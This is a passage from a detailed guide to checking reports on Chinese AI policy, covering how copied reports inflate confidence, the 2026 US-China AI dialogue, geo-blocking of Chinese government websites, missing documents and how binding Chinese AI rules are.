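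The reader can get the same answers faster with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A 20% chance is odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. For each new piece of evidence, the reader multiplies the first number by how many times more likely that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Statisticians call this multiplier the likelihood ratio, and the method is a form of Bayes' rule. With a ratio of 4, odds of 1 to 4 become 4 to 4, which is 50%. A pure rewrite has a ratio of 1, because the website would have published it whether or not the original was right.

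| What the reader has seen | Odds (true to false) | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| One report | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| That report and ten rewrites of it | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| The same, with the rewrites wrongly treated as independent | 1,048,576 to 1 | Over 99.99% |
| The first report and one separate source of equal strength | 4 to 1 | 80% |

The starting figure should come from experience with similar claims, such as the share of past rumours of new Chinese AI rules that proved right within a year. The ratio should come from the source's record on that kind of story. Hardly anyone has kept such records for Chinese AI policy, so in practice both numbers are guesses, and different guesses can give very different answers. A reader who starts at 10% and uses a ratio of 2 ends at 18%, while one who starts at 30% and uses a ratio of 8 ends at 77%. Neither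 has a reason to change the estimate again after seeing a rewrite of the same report, so the advice about copies holds even when the numbers are poor.

A report that repeats another sometimes adds independent evidence. An editor may phone the ministry before running an agency story, or a second reporter may share one informant with the first but also have another. Such reports deserve a ratio between 1 and 4. A ratio of 2 would move the reader in the example from 50% to 67%. Evidence against a claim has a ratio below 1 and lowers the odds. A source's silence can also count as evidence against a claim, if the source would normally have mentioned the matter.

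### The US–China AI dialogue: May and June 2026

The US-China talks on AI risks are a good practice case because both governments issued official accounts and many outlets rewrote them. Donald Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that the two presidents had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reported his answer and noted that the White House had not formally announced the dialogue. American officials had only talked about it in interviews. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails, but that it was hard for competitors to agree on them.

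The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the May summit lists aircraft, beef and rare earths, but not AI. The AI dialogue turned out to be real, so the omission was fairly weak evidence that Beijing had exaggerated. Each government's summary left out things that the other's included. Fortune (2026) noted that China's Commerce Ministry had published its own version a day earlier, with tariff cuts that the White House did not mention. Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026), a republished NPR report, compared the two sides on eight issues and found similar gaps. For example, the White House announced farm purchases of at least $17 billion a year, while China gave no amount.

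The more careful accounts from these weeks kept to what the two sides had confirmed. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reported that the presidents had agreed to set up talks, whose scope and format remained unclear. It noted that China had not confirmed Bessent's statement that the talks could start within four to eight weeks. Still, the word "launch" in the headline could have led people who read only that to think the talks were under way. On 25 May, Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) quoted the Foreign Ministry and added that neither side had fully disclosed the arrangements or the agenda. Trivium China's *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026), dated 3 June, still referred only to an agreement to launch talks.

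The next day, an article reported that the two countries had completed a "preliminary AI safety framework" in Geneva. This is a much bigger claim than the Foreign Ministry's, because it implies that talks had begun, had taken place in Geneva, and had already produced a finished text.

The official summaries from May contain no such framework, but they are too early to settle the matter, so later accounts are more useful. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written after an American executive order on AI in June, described the new talks as still to come. It also said that the only concrete agreement on AI between the two countries so far was a November 2024 understanding that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September, Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) still offered advice for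 a dialogue due later that month, and mentioned a report denying that the dialogue would take place.

The two governments did hold a dialogue on AI in Geneva, but that was on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs, it produced no joint statement or new framework of rules.

None of these official statements or later accounts supports the 4 June article, and several conflict with it. The claim is therefore not reliable enough to repeat without an official text or a named participant to support it. The comparison cannot show how the claim arose or rule out a meeting that neither government announced.

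### The dialogue from September to November

Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 16 September that the United States was open to discussing shared risks in AI talks that weekend. By then, a post from the state broadcaster CCTV had set out what many read as Beijing's conditions. Under these conditions, the talks would separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and Washington would apply any rules to its own companies first. The Center for American Progress took the post seriously but warned against reading too much into it.

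Chinese and US officials met in New York on Sunday 20 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report, mentioned AI in one sentence at the end of an account of trade talks between Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026), an AFP story, added that they had discussed a channel for raising concerns about AI.

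Four days later a Commerce Ministry spokesman, He Yadong, described this as the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade consultation mechanism. The headline of Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) mentions the mechanism in a different part of the sentence, so a reader who skims it could conclude that the two countries had never held AI talks. His full statement is consistent with the 2024 AI talks in Geneva, which the Foreign Ministry led on the Chinese side.

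Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, though American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. The article, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, was last updated at 21:50 UTC on 25 September. Less than six hours later, the White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit, which announced both a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Reports of that announcement have different dates because it came out on Friday night in Washington, which was Saturday in UTC.

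Dozens of outlets could have covered the incident channel without adding any evidence beyond those two governments' statements. Three articles, for example, all trace back to the White House. The New Indian Express' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) is an AFP story that attributes the news to the White House. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), on ChinaTechNews, also attributes it to the White House and adds that Beijing had not immediately commented. The text still contains a sign-up form for the Manila Times newsletter, which shows where it came from. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, also cites the White House.

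A second origin appeared on Saturday with Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a four-sentence news flash confirming the dialogue and the channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) then reported what both governments had announced. CBS credits the Associated Press, and the ABC page is a wire story whose summary shares a long run of words with the CBS opening, so the two reports probably come from the same agency copy. All these reports trace back to two origins, one for each government.

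The two governments negotiated the announcement together, so they are not independent sources in the way that two newspapers with separate informants are. Their matching statements are still about the best evidence available that each made the promise to the other, but they are much weaker evidence that the channel works.

The official texts also differ a little. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), another story on ChinaTechNews, quotes both. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and China's State Council promised it "in November 2026". The White House called the subject "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and according to CBS News it said that the two leaders had agreed on this term. The State Council's English text uses "AI" throughout. The White House is therefore the only source for the claim that Xi accepted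 the new name, and the State Council's wording is evidence against it. Because the terms differ, a search for "AI dialogue" could miss the American document.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In his New York speech nine days earlier, Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Michelle Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the leaders were friendly but still at odds over AI chips and export controls. A report that the presidents met is not enough to confirm that the promised November round took place, which would require either government's account of the round itself.

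On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) attributes the claim to him in its headline. If he described the agreement accurately, it goes well beyond the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. However many outlets repeat the claim, it comes from one named official, who took part in the trip and has an interest in its success. A matching Chinese statement would strengthen it a great deal. Comparing the wording also matters, because "involved in" and "in control of" are different commitments.

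### How social credit became a score for every citizen

Reports that copy one another can repeat a mistake for years. In June 2014 the State Council published a plan to build a "social credit system" by 2020. It was a loose programme to make companies, officials, courts and citizens more trustworthy, largely by collecting and sharing records, and it did not propose a single score for every citizen. In January 2015 an affiliate of Alibaba launched Sesame Credit, a voluntary commercial rating that gave users of its payment app a score between 350 and 950. Many Western articles conflated the two and described a government score that would rise and fall with a person's shopping and friendships. In October 2018 Mike Pence, then the American vice-president, warned in a speech of an "Orwellian system" built around a social credit score.

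Jeremy Daum of China Law Translate had already challenged this account in *China through a glass, darkly* (2017) by going back to the Chinese documents. Later research largely supported him. In *China's social credit score – untangling myth from reality* (2022), Vincent Brussee of MERICS described a fragmented, mostly low-tech system that targeted companies more than individuals and had no national score for citizens.

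Parts of the popular story about social credit were true, so it is also a mistake to dismiss it as a myth. Courts blacklisted people who failed to pay court-ordered debts and barred them from buying plane and high-speed train tickets. A few places, such as the city of Rongcheng in Shandong province, experimented with points for residents.

Tracing would have caught the original error quite early. Many of the articles led back to two real sources, a government plan that had no universal score and a company's product that had no government authority. Neither supported the combined claim of a universal government score. The procedure therefore starts with the exact wording of a claim, because a link to a genuine Chinese document proves little if the document is about something else.

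### Grading the source and the claim separately

Intelligence services have a shorthand for some of these judgments, often called the Admiralty code. An analyst gives the source a letter for its reliability and the claim a number for its credibility. British naval intelligence developed the code around the start of the Second World War, and NATO and many police forces use versions of it.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the claim |
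|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

The two grades are separate because a source's reliability does not determine whether a particular claim is true. A reader who had never come across the publisher of the 4 June article might grade it F5, because they know nothing about the source and the claim conflicts with better-attested accounts. Bessent's statement on military AI might get B3 or C3, depending on how far the reader trusts an official's description of their own side's success. F and 6 mean that the analyst has no basis for a judgement, not that the source or claim is bad. They are often the right grades for a new website.

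A source's letter grade can mislead readers if they apply it to every subject. Xinhua deserves close to an A on what the Chinese government has announced, but a much lower grade on whether officials enforce those rules. The words in the table are also vague. *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production* (Irwin and Mandel, 2019) reviewed research on such scales and found that users interpreted the same grade quite differently. Users also tended to give matching grades on both scales, rating a trusted source's claim "probably true" more or less automatically, which defeats the purpose of having two scales.

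The grades are still helpful in notes, where "C3, one named US official, no Chinese text found yet" is more useful a month later than "reported". But the code depends on tracing, because the top grade for a claim requires confirmation by other sources. An analyst who has not checked where those sources got their information could easily give that grade to ten copies of the same report.

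## Finding the Chinese text, and allowing for what is not published

The best way to confirm a report about a Chinese rule is to check it against the Chinese text. Readers abroad can find most binding national rules on AI online, even if they know little Chinese. But some official websites do not open outside China, some pages disappear within a couple of years, and officials never publish certain documents. People often confuse these problems, taking a page that will not load as a sign of secrecy.

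### How much of the official web opens abroad

In *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall* (2026), Vincent Brussee, who had earlier studied the social credit system for MERICS, tested access to all 13,508 websites in the Chinese government's official register. He ran the test in November 2025 from 14 locations, with Shanghai as the baseline, and sent the requests through home internet connections so that they would look like ordinary visits. He tried each site three times from each location, with a 15-second limit per attempt.

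From Shanghai, 91.3% of the sites opened, compared with 66.4% from Hong Kong and 64.9% from Taiwan. Everywhere else the share was below half, ranging from 46.7% in the Netherlands to 49.7% in South Africa. Being near China did not help much, because Japan and Singapore were in that range too.

Only a small part of this gap came from deliberate blocking. When accessed from the United States, 1,125 of the sites (8.3%) showed clear signs of geo-blocking (refusing to serve pages to visitors from certain countries). About 39% timed out. Some of those might also have refused the request if it had arrived, so Brussee estimated that up to 10.5% of the sites block foreign visitors.

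That adjustment may be slightly low. Brussee assumed that 5.6% of the sites that timed out would have refused the request, because 5.6% of all sites did. But among the sites that a request could reach, nearer 10% refused it, which would bring the total to about 12%. This assumes that the sites that timed out behave like the rest, which may be wrong because they cluster in particular cities.

### Telling a block from a time-out

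A web page can fail to load at several points. The browser first looks up the site's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS). It then sends a request through a series of routers to the site's server, which returns a three-digit code. Codes that begin with 2 mean success, and 403 means "Forbidden".

Brussee counted 403 codes as deliberate blocks because spot checks and the comparison with Shanghai showed that nearly all of them depended on the visitor's location. He also counted failed DNS look-ups. A technical fault can cause these, but the managers of a large government site would soon fix it, and the dozens of cases he examined affected only look-ups from outside China. A request that times out never reaches the server, so there is no refusal to record.

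Several findings suggest that most time-outs are not deliberate. Time-outs are more common in places far from China's main internet gateways in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, and they tend to affect nearly every government site in a city. There are not many in Xinjiang and Tibet, where a censor would have most to hide. Brussee also traced a request from the Netherlands to a provincial department in Shaanxi, which entered China fairly quickly but then bounced between routers in Huizhou, Beijing and Taiyuan and never arrived.

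The cause could still be political. Researchers have suggested that the Great Firewall, China's system for censoring foreign websites, slows traffic by inspecting it, though they have not proved it. Local officials also have little reason to pay for better foreign connections.

| What the browser shows | Probable cause | Share of sites, tested from abroad | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 403 "Forbidden" | Deliberate block at the server | 5.5–7% | Another official site or a web archive |
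| "Server not found" | Usually a deliberate block in the DNS | 2–3% | The same |
| Nothing, then a time-out | Congestion or poor routing inside China | 38–40% | Another hour or another connection |
| 502 "Bad Gateway" or another error | A broken site, a defence against robots or, occasionally, a hidden block | About 5.5% | A test from inside China |

A reader can repeat part of this check with a website-testing service that has servers in China. If the page loads there but returns a 403 error at home, the block is probably real. A contact in Hong Kong or Taiwan may also help, because about a third of the sites that block the rest of the world admit visitors from those two places.

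Brussee found no public Chinese policy that mentions geo-blocking, so the motive for it is uncertain. Central inspectors fail a government website outright if it leaks state secrets. They also check how fast it loads, but the rules do not require them to test from abroad. A local official who blocks foreign visitors therefore reduces the risk of failing over a leak without losing marks for speed. In 2022 the State Council also warned that outsiders could work out secrets by combining many harmless documents. Brussee thinks this kind of concern is a likely motive but calls the evidence circumstantial.

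### Ministries and localities

National bodies' websites were easier to reach from abroad than local ones, which helps anyone following national AI rules. Provincial sites did better than those of cities and counties. In *禁境外访问的官网藏何秘密？*, an article in the Chinese edition of *The Epoch Times*, Tang and Gu (2026) tested the sites of the State Council's 26 ministries and commissions. Only three, those of the civil affairs, natural resources and housing ministries, failed to open normally from abroad. MIIT, MOFCOM, the science ministry and the NDRC were not among the failures. The newspaper is hostile to the Communist Party and had reason to report more blocked sites, so the short list is fairly believable. The test did not cover the CAC, which is not one of the 26.

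Local AI policy is harder to access because some local governments block foreign visitors from their websites. Anhui and Henan are the only provinces that do this on a large scale, but the cities that block include Hefei, Anhui's capital and home to the speech-recognition company iFlytek. Some departments of Beijing's city government also block foreign visitors.

Unlike most national bodies, the Supreme People's Court has blocked foreign visitors from its Chinese-language site since September 2023, so readers abroad may have to find a copy of its 2026 opinion on AI liability elsewhere. Other blocks have been temporary. The national legislature shut out most foreign visitors for three days in May 2024, and Jiangxi province blocked foreign access to its provincial sites in early 2025 but had stopped by November.

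MERICS's *The increasing challenge of obtaining information from Xi's China*, a 2024 study that Brussee co-wrote, found that 74% of 517 government sites opened from abroad and that 3% blocked foreigners. The 517 were the most visited government sites, whereas the later test included thousands of small local ones, so the two results do not show that blocking tripled in two years.

### From "unreachable" to "blocked"

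Several accounts of Brussee's study did not distinguish blocks from time-outs. The February 2026 newsletter of the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC 2026) covered the study in one sentence, which mentioned efforts to restrict foreign access but not the time-outs. Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship, summarised the study as evidence of a systematic pattern of sites "actively blocking" foreigners, although Brussee had written that it was impossible to speak of a centralised strategy.

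Li (2026), in *China's 'Reverse Firewall'*, gave the 10% and 40% figures correctly, but wrote that researchers blamed many of the time-outs on bottlenecks and "restrictions on cross-border internet traffic". The word "restrictions" suggests that someone decided to limit the traffic, which Brussee had not found. Li then interpreted the whole pattern as "an increasingly selective information strategy". Tang and Gu's article also mentions restrictions alongside bottlenecks, but the two articles are not independent, because Li credits Tang and Gu as contributors.

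Brussee's terms probably encouraged the mistake. "Reverse Great Firewall" sounds like one deliberate system, and he includes the time-outs in his list of its access restrictions. But even a short summary can avoid the mistake. A forum post also titled *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, which Brussee reviewed in draft, explains in a few lines that the time-outs cannot be directly attributed to geo-blocking. A fair one-sentence summary would be that about half of Chinese government websites did not load from most foreign locations, and about a tenth were blocking foreigners on purpose.

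### A search routine for readers abroad

The titles of official Chinese documents follow a pattern that readers can learn without knowing Chinese. The issuer's name often comes first, followed by 关于 ("concerning"), the subject, and the type of document, such as 通知 (notice) or 意见 (opinions). The marks 《 》 enclose the title of another document, and 征求意见稿 means that the text is a draft for comment.

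Many documents also have a number. For example, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *中国科学院2026年第一季度政府网站抽查工作情况报告* (2026), a routine report on website inspections, cites a notice as 国办秘函〔2016〕48号. The characters before the bracket identify it as a letter from the secretariat of the State Council's General Office. The year is in brackets, and 48号 means "number 48". Binding rules from ministries usually have an order number instead, with the character 令 (order).

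1. Get the exact title and number in Chinese. A good newsletter links to the original or prints its name. If it gives only an English title, a machine translation of that title is a starting point, but the official wording will probably differ.
2. Search for the title in quotation marks, then search the issuer's own website. An individual page sometimes opens when the front page does not, as Tang and Gu found with the Central Party School, where the Party trains senior officials.
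3. Try the State Council's policy database (国务院政策文件库), which holds ministries' documents as well as the cabinet's own.
4. Try the other bodies that signed the document. Seven bodies issued the 2023 generative AI rules, so a reader who cannot open one site has six more to try.
5. Look for a reprint in Xinhua or the People's Daily. The characters 全文 mean "full text", which matters because many news reports only summarise.
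6. Put the original web address into the Wayback Machine or another web archive. These services are not immune to blocking. Brussee used the Wayback Machine's records to date Anhui's block to October 2022, so for some sites the recent copies contain only an error message.
7. Ask a university library for access to PKULaw (北大法宝), Peking University's database of laws and policies. Full texts require a subscription. It also keeps some cancelled documents that ministries have removed from their own sites.
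8. Check published translations, such as those of China Law Translate and CSET. They often link to the Chinese or print it alongside, and a reader with no Chinese at all may prefer to begin here. Official English versions are also worth a look, though they are translations too.

One official copy is normally enough to confirm that a document exists. For an important decision, it is worth comparing two copies and checking that any attachments are complete. The main page may be only a short notice, with the rule or catalogue itself in a separate file.

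Virtual private networks, which make a visitor appear to be in another place, are of limited help. China restricts unlicensed ones, so most established providers have no servers there, and Brussee warns that those that do may not be secure. There may also be a legal risk. MERICS thought China's amended Anti-Espionage Law appeared to target people who find creative ways around restrictions. Anyone who travels to China, or has colleagues or relatives there, should take advice before trying to get past a deliberate block. Using a reprint or an archived copy avoids the problem.

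### What to save as proof

Documents can disappear, so it makes sense to save them when they are first found. Brussee checked more than 4,000 links to official documents from 2021 and found that 80.2% still worked in October 2023. About 10% failed because the website would not load, and 7.7% had broken when the site's managers rebuilt it. Only 1.9% led to a working site where somebody had removed the document. A dead link is therefore usually the result of poor website maintenance, though the few deleted documents may well include the ones outsiders most want to see.

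A useful record contains:

- the full page as a PDF, with its web address and the date and time of the visit;
- every attachment, in its original format;
- the Chinese title, document number and issuers, and the dates on which they issued and published it;
- a copy in a public web archive, made on the same day.

The archived copy is the most convincing evidence because the person making the claim cannot alter it. A screenshot alone is weak evidence because anyone can edit one. If the page does not load, the error code, time and place are also worth recording.

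Saved copies also show when officials change a text. The MERICS study describes how three local governments in Xinjiang removed reports containing population figures and later put them back without the sensitive parts. Someone who looked only at the later version would have found a working official page with no sign that anything was missing. Saving copies also helps with AI rules, where a final text may replace a draft.

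### Databases that closed to foreign users

Some of the best-known losses of access involve commercial and academic databases. *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty*, published by The China Project in July 2023, described losses since that April. CNKI, the main database of Chinese academic work, had cut foreign institutions off from theses, conference papers, census data and statistical yearbooks. Qichacha, which holds company records, had begun to require a Chinese phone number. Its rival Tianyancha could be reached only from internet addresses in mainland China, and overseas users of Wind, a financial data service, reported losing access.

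These restrictions seem to have lasted. Brussee's 2026 study still listed CNKI, Qichacha and Wind as examples of lost foreign access and mentioned no reopening. In November 2025 Aiqicha, Baidu's company database, displayed a notice that it "temporarily" did not support visits from outside mainland China. CNKI's terms can vary between institutions, so a university librarian is the best person to ask.

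CNKI is still partly accessible. A Leiden researcher told The China Project that he could still use the sections most important to his work. Ministries do not rely on any of these databases to publish AI rules, so the lost access matters more for finding out what Chinese scholars have written about a draft law, or for finding out who owns an AI company.

Beijing's restrictions on data may also affect what intermediaries can find out. According to The China Project, the Wall Street Journal reported in May 2023 that research by CSET and another Washington think tank had contributed to the decision to impose them. Some of that research dealt with the Chinese military's use of AI. CSET said its work had continued.

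### Documents that officials never publish

No search will find a document that officials have withheld. Missingness is the gap between the documents that exist and those a researcher can find. To measure it, Brussee collected around 310,000 policy documents and related texts from more than 80 official websites between 2021 and 2023. He then looked for missing serial numbers and for documents that other texts cited but nobody had published.

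The State Council published 88% of its most authoritative documents, the guofa (国发) series, in 2018, the peak year, but only 54.5% in 2022. Its General Office published 88% of its own series, guobanfa (国办发), in 2020 and 75% in 2022. The MERICS study reports that the share for the State Council's top-level documents fell from 88% in 2015 to 68% in 2022, and it probably differs because it counted several series together. These figures cover documents on every subject, and the CAC and the ministries have issued almost all of China's AI rules, so the figures do not measure the share of AI documents that is public.

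Whether a document is published depends heavily on its subject. Officials are more likely to publish documents that affect people's daily lives, such as those on education or the environment, than documents on security, Party affairs or internal procedure. Science and technology is among the less open fields. The best-known example is the science and innovation plan for 2021 to 2025, which the science ministry never released, although local documents confirm that it exists.

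Some AI safety documents are likely to be published, and others are likely to be withheld. A rule on chatbots for children affects daily life, and companies need to read it to comply. An assessment of how Chinese models might help someone build a biological weapon concerns science and national security, and it might also count as internal work. The published record therefore probably makes Chinese policy look more concerned with consumer harms, and less with frontier AI risks, than it is, though nobody knows by how much.

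China's regulations on government disclosure cover administrative bodies but not Party bodies, and MERICS counts the CAC among the bodies they exclude. The CAC publishes its rules and drafts, but outsiders cannot use the regulations to request its internal papers, as they might try to do with MIIT.

### Estimating the total from serial numbers

Serial numbers can give a rough idea of how many documents an office has issued, including unpublished ones. Statisticians call this kind of estimation problem the German tank problem, because the Allies used serial numbers from captured tanks to estimate German tank production in the Second World War.

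Suppose an office numbers its documents from 1 to N over a year. Outsiders can see k of them, and the highest number they can see is m. There must be m − k hidden documents below m. The visible documents divide these into k gaps, one in front of each visible number, though some gaps may be empty. The average gap therefore contains (m − k)/k documents, which is the same as m/k − 1. If the visible documents are a random sample, the gap above m should be about as long as the others. Adding it to m gives the estimate:

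N = m + m/k − 1

A more formal argument gives the same formula. The chance that the highest visible number is m is the number of ways to choose k − 1 documents from the m − 1 below it, divided by the number of ways to choose k documents from N. Averaging m over these probabilities gives an expected highest number of k(N + 1)/(k + 1). Setting this equal to the observed m and solving for N gives the estimate.

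For example, suppose a ministry has published numbers 2, 5, 6, 11 and 14 of a series. Then k is 5 and m is 14, so the estimate is 14 + 14/5 − 1 = 15.8, or about 16 documents. The ministry has therefore published roughly a third of the series.

With only five documents, the estimate is quite uncertain. If the ministry had issued 24, five chosen at random would all be numbered 14 or lower less than 5% of the time, so a total of 24 or more is unlikely but possible. If the total were 23, 22% would be public. If the ministry did not skip any numbers, it issued at least 14 documents, so at most 36% are public. This upper limit holds even if the five are not a random sample.

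The estimate assumes that the published documents are a random sample, but officials do not choose what to publish at random. Suppose an office issues 40 documents and publishes only the first five. The formula gives 5 + 5/5 − 1 = 5, so the office would seem to have published everything. If it publishes only the last five, the formula gives 40 + 40/5 − 1 = 47, which is too many. The method also misses any secret documents that the office numbers in a separate series.

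Secrecy about one subject distorts the total less, as long as documents on that subject are spread evenly through the year, but it makes the average misleading. Suppose 10 of the 16 documents in the example concern everyday matters, six concern advanced technology, and all five public documents concern everyday matters. Then half of the everyday documents are public and none of the technology documents are, so the overall figure of 31% describes neither group.

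Brussee's figures for the State Council are more reliable than this small example. When more than half of a series is public, m/k is less than 2, so the formula adds less than one document to the highest known number. The result therefore depends almost entirely on gaps in the published numbers, which anyone can count. It would be badly wrong only if the State Council withheld a long run of documents at the end of the year or left many numbers unused.

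### What finding nothing can tell a reader

A failed search is strong evidence against a claim only if the search would probably have succeeded had the claim been true. Suppose a reader gives a rumoured document a 50% chance of existing. If it is a binding rule, a full search might find it 95% of the time when it exists, and will always find nothing when it doesn't. Finding nothing therefore multiplies the odds by 0.05, and the chance falls from 50% to about 5%. For an internal technology plan, a search might succeed only 20% of the time, so finding nothing multiplies the odds by 0.8 and the chance falls only to 44%. These success rates are guesses, but the difference between them reflects what Brussee found about disclosure.

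| What someone claims exists | Would a reader expect to find it? | What finding nothing suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A binding rule already in force | Almost always | The claim is probably wrong |
| An official draft open for comment | Almost always | No public consultation has begun, though an internal draft may exist |
| A national plan for science or technology | Often not | Very little |
| An internal report or a request for approval | Rarely | Almost nothing |
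| Any document from the past three weeks | Perhaps not yet | Very little until a second search |

The last row allows for the normal delay. At several of the bodies Brussee studied, the average time between issuing a document and publishing it had settled at around 10 to 20 days, but much longer delays still happen. For example, Henan's provincial government published four documents from 2017 two to three years late.

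A search that finds nothing is informative only if the relevant websites opened. If the issuer's site timed out and the reader tried nowhere else, the search is not evidence about whether the document exists. It also helps to look for indirect traces, because lower-level governments usually cite the national document they are carrying out. This is how outsiders know about the missing science plan. If a supposed national AI policy is a year old and no province or city has mentioned it, that is much stronger evidence against it than a missing page on one ministry's site.

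An empty search result is not evidence that a document is secret, since the search would also find nothing if the document had never existed. A missing serial number is better evidence because it suggests that officials issued something. But it does not show what the document was about, so an analyst who says it must be an AI rule is guessing.

In notes, "no public text found by 5 December; MIIT and State Council sites both opened" is more accurate than "no such rule exists" or "Beijing has not released the rule". The next person can also see from it where to look again.

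## Establishing whether a document binds anyone

After finding the Chinese text, a reader still has to work out whether anyone must obey it. English-language reports use "rules", "regulations" and "law" for documents with very different legal force, and sometimes treat a plan to write a law as the law itself. Six questions settle most cases, and the answers are usually in the title, the opening articles and the last few articles. A machine translation is good enough to find them.

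| Question | Where the Chinese text answers it | What tends to happen in English news |
|---|---|---|
| Who issued it? | The name at the head or foot of the text | Survives, though "China" often replaces the agency |
| Under what power? | The document type in the title; the first article, which often names the laws behind it | Usually lost |
| Is it a draft? | 征求意见稿 (draft for comment), 草案 (draft or bill), 建议稿 (somebody's proposal) | Survives at first, then drops out of later mentions |
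| When does it take effect? | Usually the last article: 自…起施行 ("in force from …") | Often survives, but writers confuse it with the date of issue |
| Whom does it oblige? | An early article on scope; 应当 ("shall") and 不得 ("must not") mark duties, 鼓励 ("encourage") does not | Main target survives, exemptions get lost |
| What is the penalty? | An article near the end, often under 法律责任 ("legal liability") | Often lost, especially if there is none |

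The last column is a judgment based on cases like those below. Nobody seems to have counted.

A document's type limits the penalties it can create. Under China's Administrative Penalty Law, a ministry's rule on a matter that no higher law covers can create only a warning, public criticism or a fine up to a ceiling set by the State Council. A notice, an opinion or a plan cannot create any penalty. If a report says that a ministry's "guidelines" carry huge fines, either the document is of another type or the fines come from another law.

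Even a binding rule may carry less weight in court than with a regulator. The 2023 generative AI measures prohibit providers from infringing intellectual property when they train models. In *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026), published in the prosecutors' newspaper Procuratorate Daily (检察日报), the lawyer Zeng Lin says the measures are only a departmental rule. A court can therefore use them to explain how careful a provider should have been, but it cannot decide on that basis alone who owns a copyright or whether someone infringed it.

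A document's legal force can also be limited to one place. A city's regulation can bind companies there, but it imposes no duties on a company in another province. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state magazine Outlook (瞭望), describes local AI legislation as exploratory work for later safety rules.

### Three labels that mislead

AsiaOne's *China releases draft cyberbullying law covering AI-enabled abuse* (2026) describes a document the CAC published on 29 July 2026 as a "draft law". The issuer, date and draft status are clear from the English, but the type of document is not, because the CAC cannot pass laws. It can write its own rule, which journalists may loosely call a law, or prepare a bill that needs the legislature's approval. The Chinese title would show which this is, since a law's name ends in 法, while a departmental rule's usually ends in 办法 (measures) or 规定 (provisions).

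An English translation of a draft can also appear after the final text. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026) is dated 12 May 2026, but it translates the August 2025 draft of MIIT's measures on AI ethics. MIIT and its partners had issued the final measures on 2 April 2026. Although CSET clearly labels the text as a draft for public feedback, someone who sorts search results by date could easily take it for the latest version.

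A single loose word can make a document that never had legal force sound binding. *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework*, a summary from CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, called TC260's voluntary framework "an updated set of rules". The summary still has the words "ChatGPT said" at the top.

### The national AI law, from 2023 to 2026

China has been expected to pass a national AI law for more than three years. In its annual legislative plan for 2023, the State Council listed a draft AI Law among the bills it was preparing to submit to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes most laws. The listing was official, but there was no text. A legislative plan is a list of work for drafters and places no obligations on companies.

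DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), an August discussion of the prospects by six analysts, describes the announcement as a sign of "more holistic legislative thinking" to come. That cautious reading has held up better than Sheehan's forecast of a draft in late 2023 or 2024, though that forecast was reasonable at the time and the State Council did repeat the item in its 2024 plan.

#### The scholars' drafts

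The announcement set off a competition among legal scholars. In August 2023 a group led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a "model law". A note above the English text in DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) identifies it as an unofficial scholars' draft. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*, the group issued a second version in 2024 and a third in 2025, which added protection for whistleblowers and widened the scope of ethics reviews. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, lists 30 authors and describes a licensing system that varies with risk.

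Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law led work on the rival draft, which appeared in March 2024. It sets out when developers, providers and users are liable for misuse. It would also let developers train models on copyrighted material in most cases.

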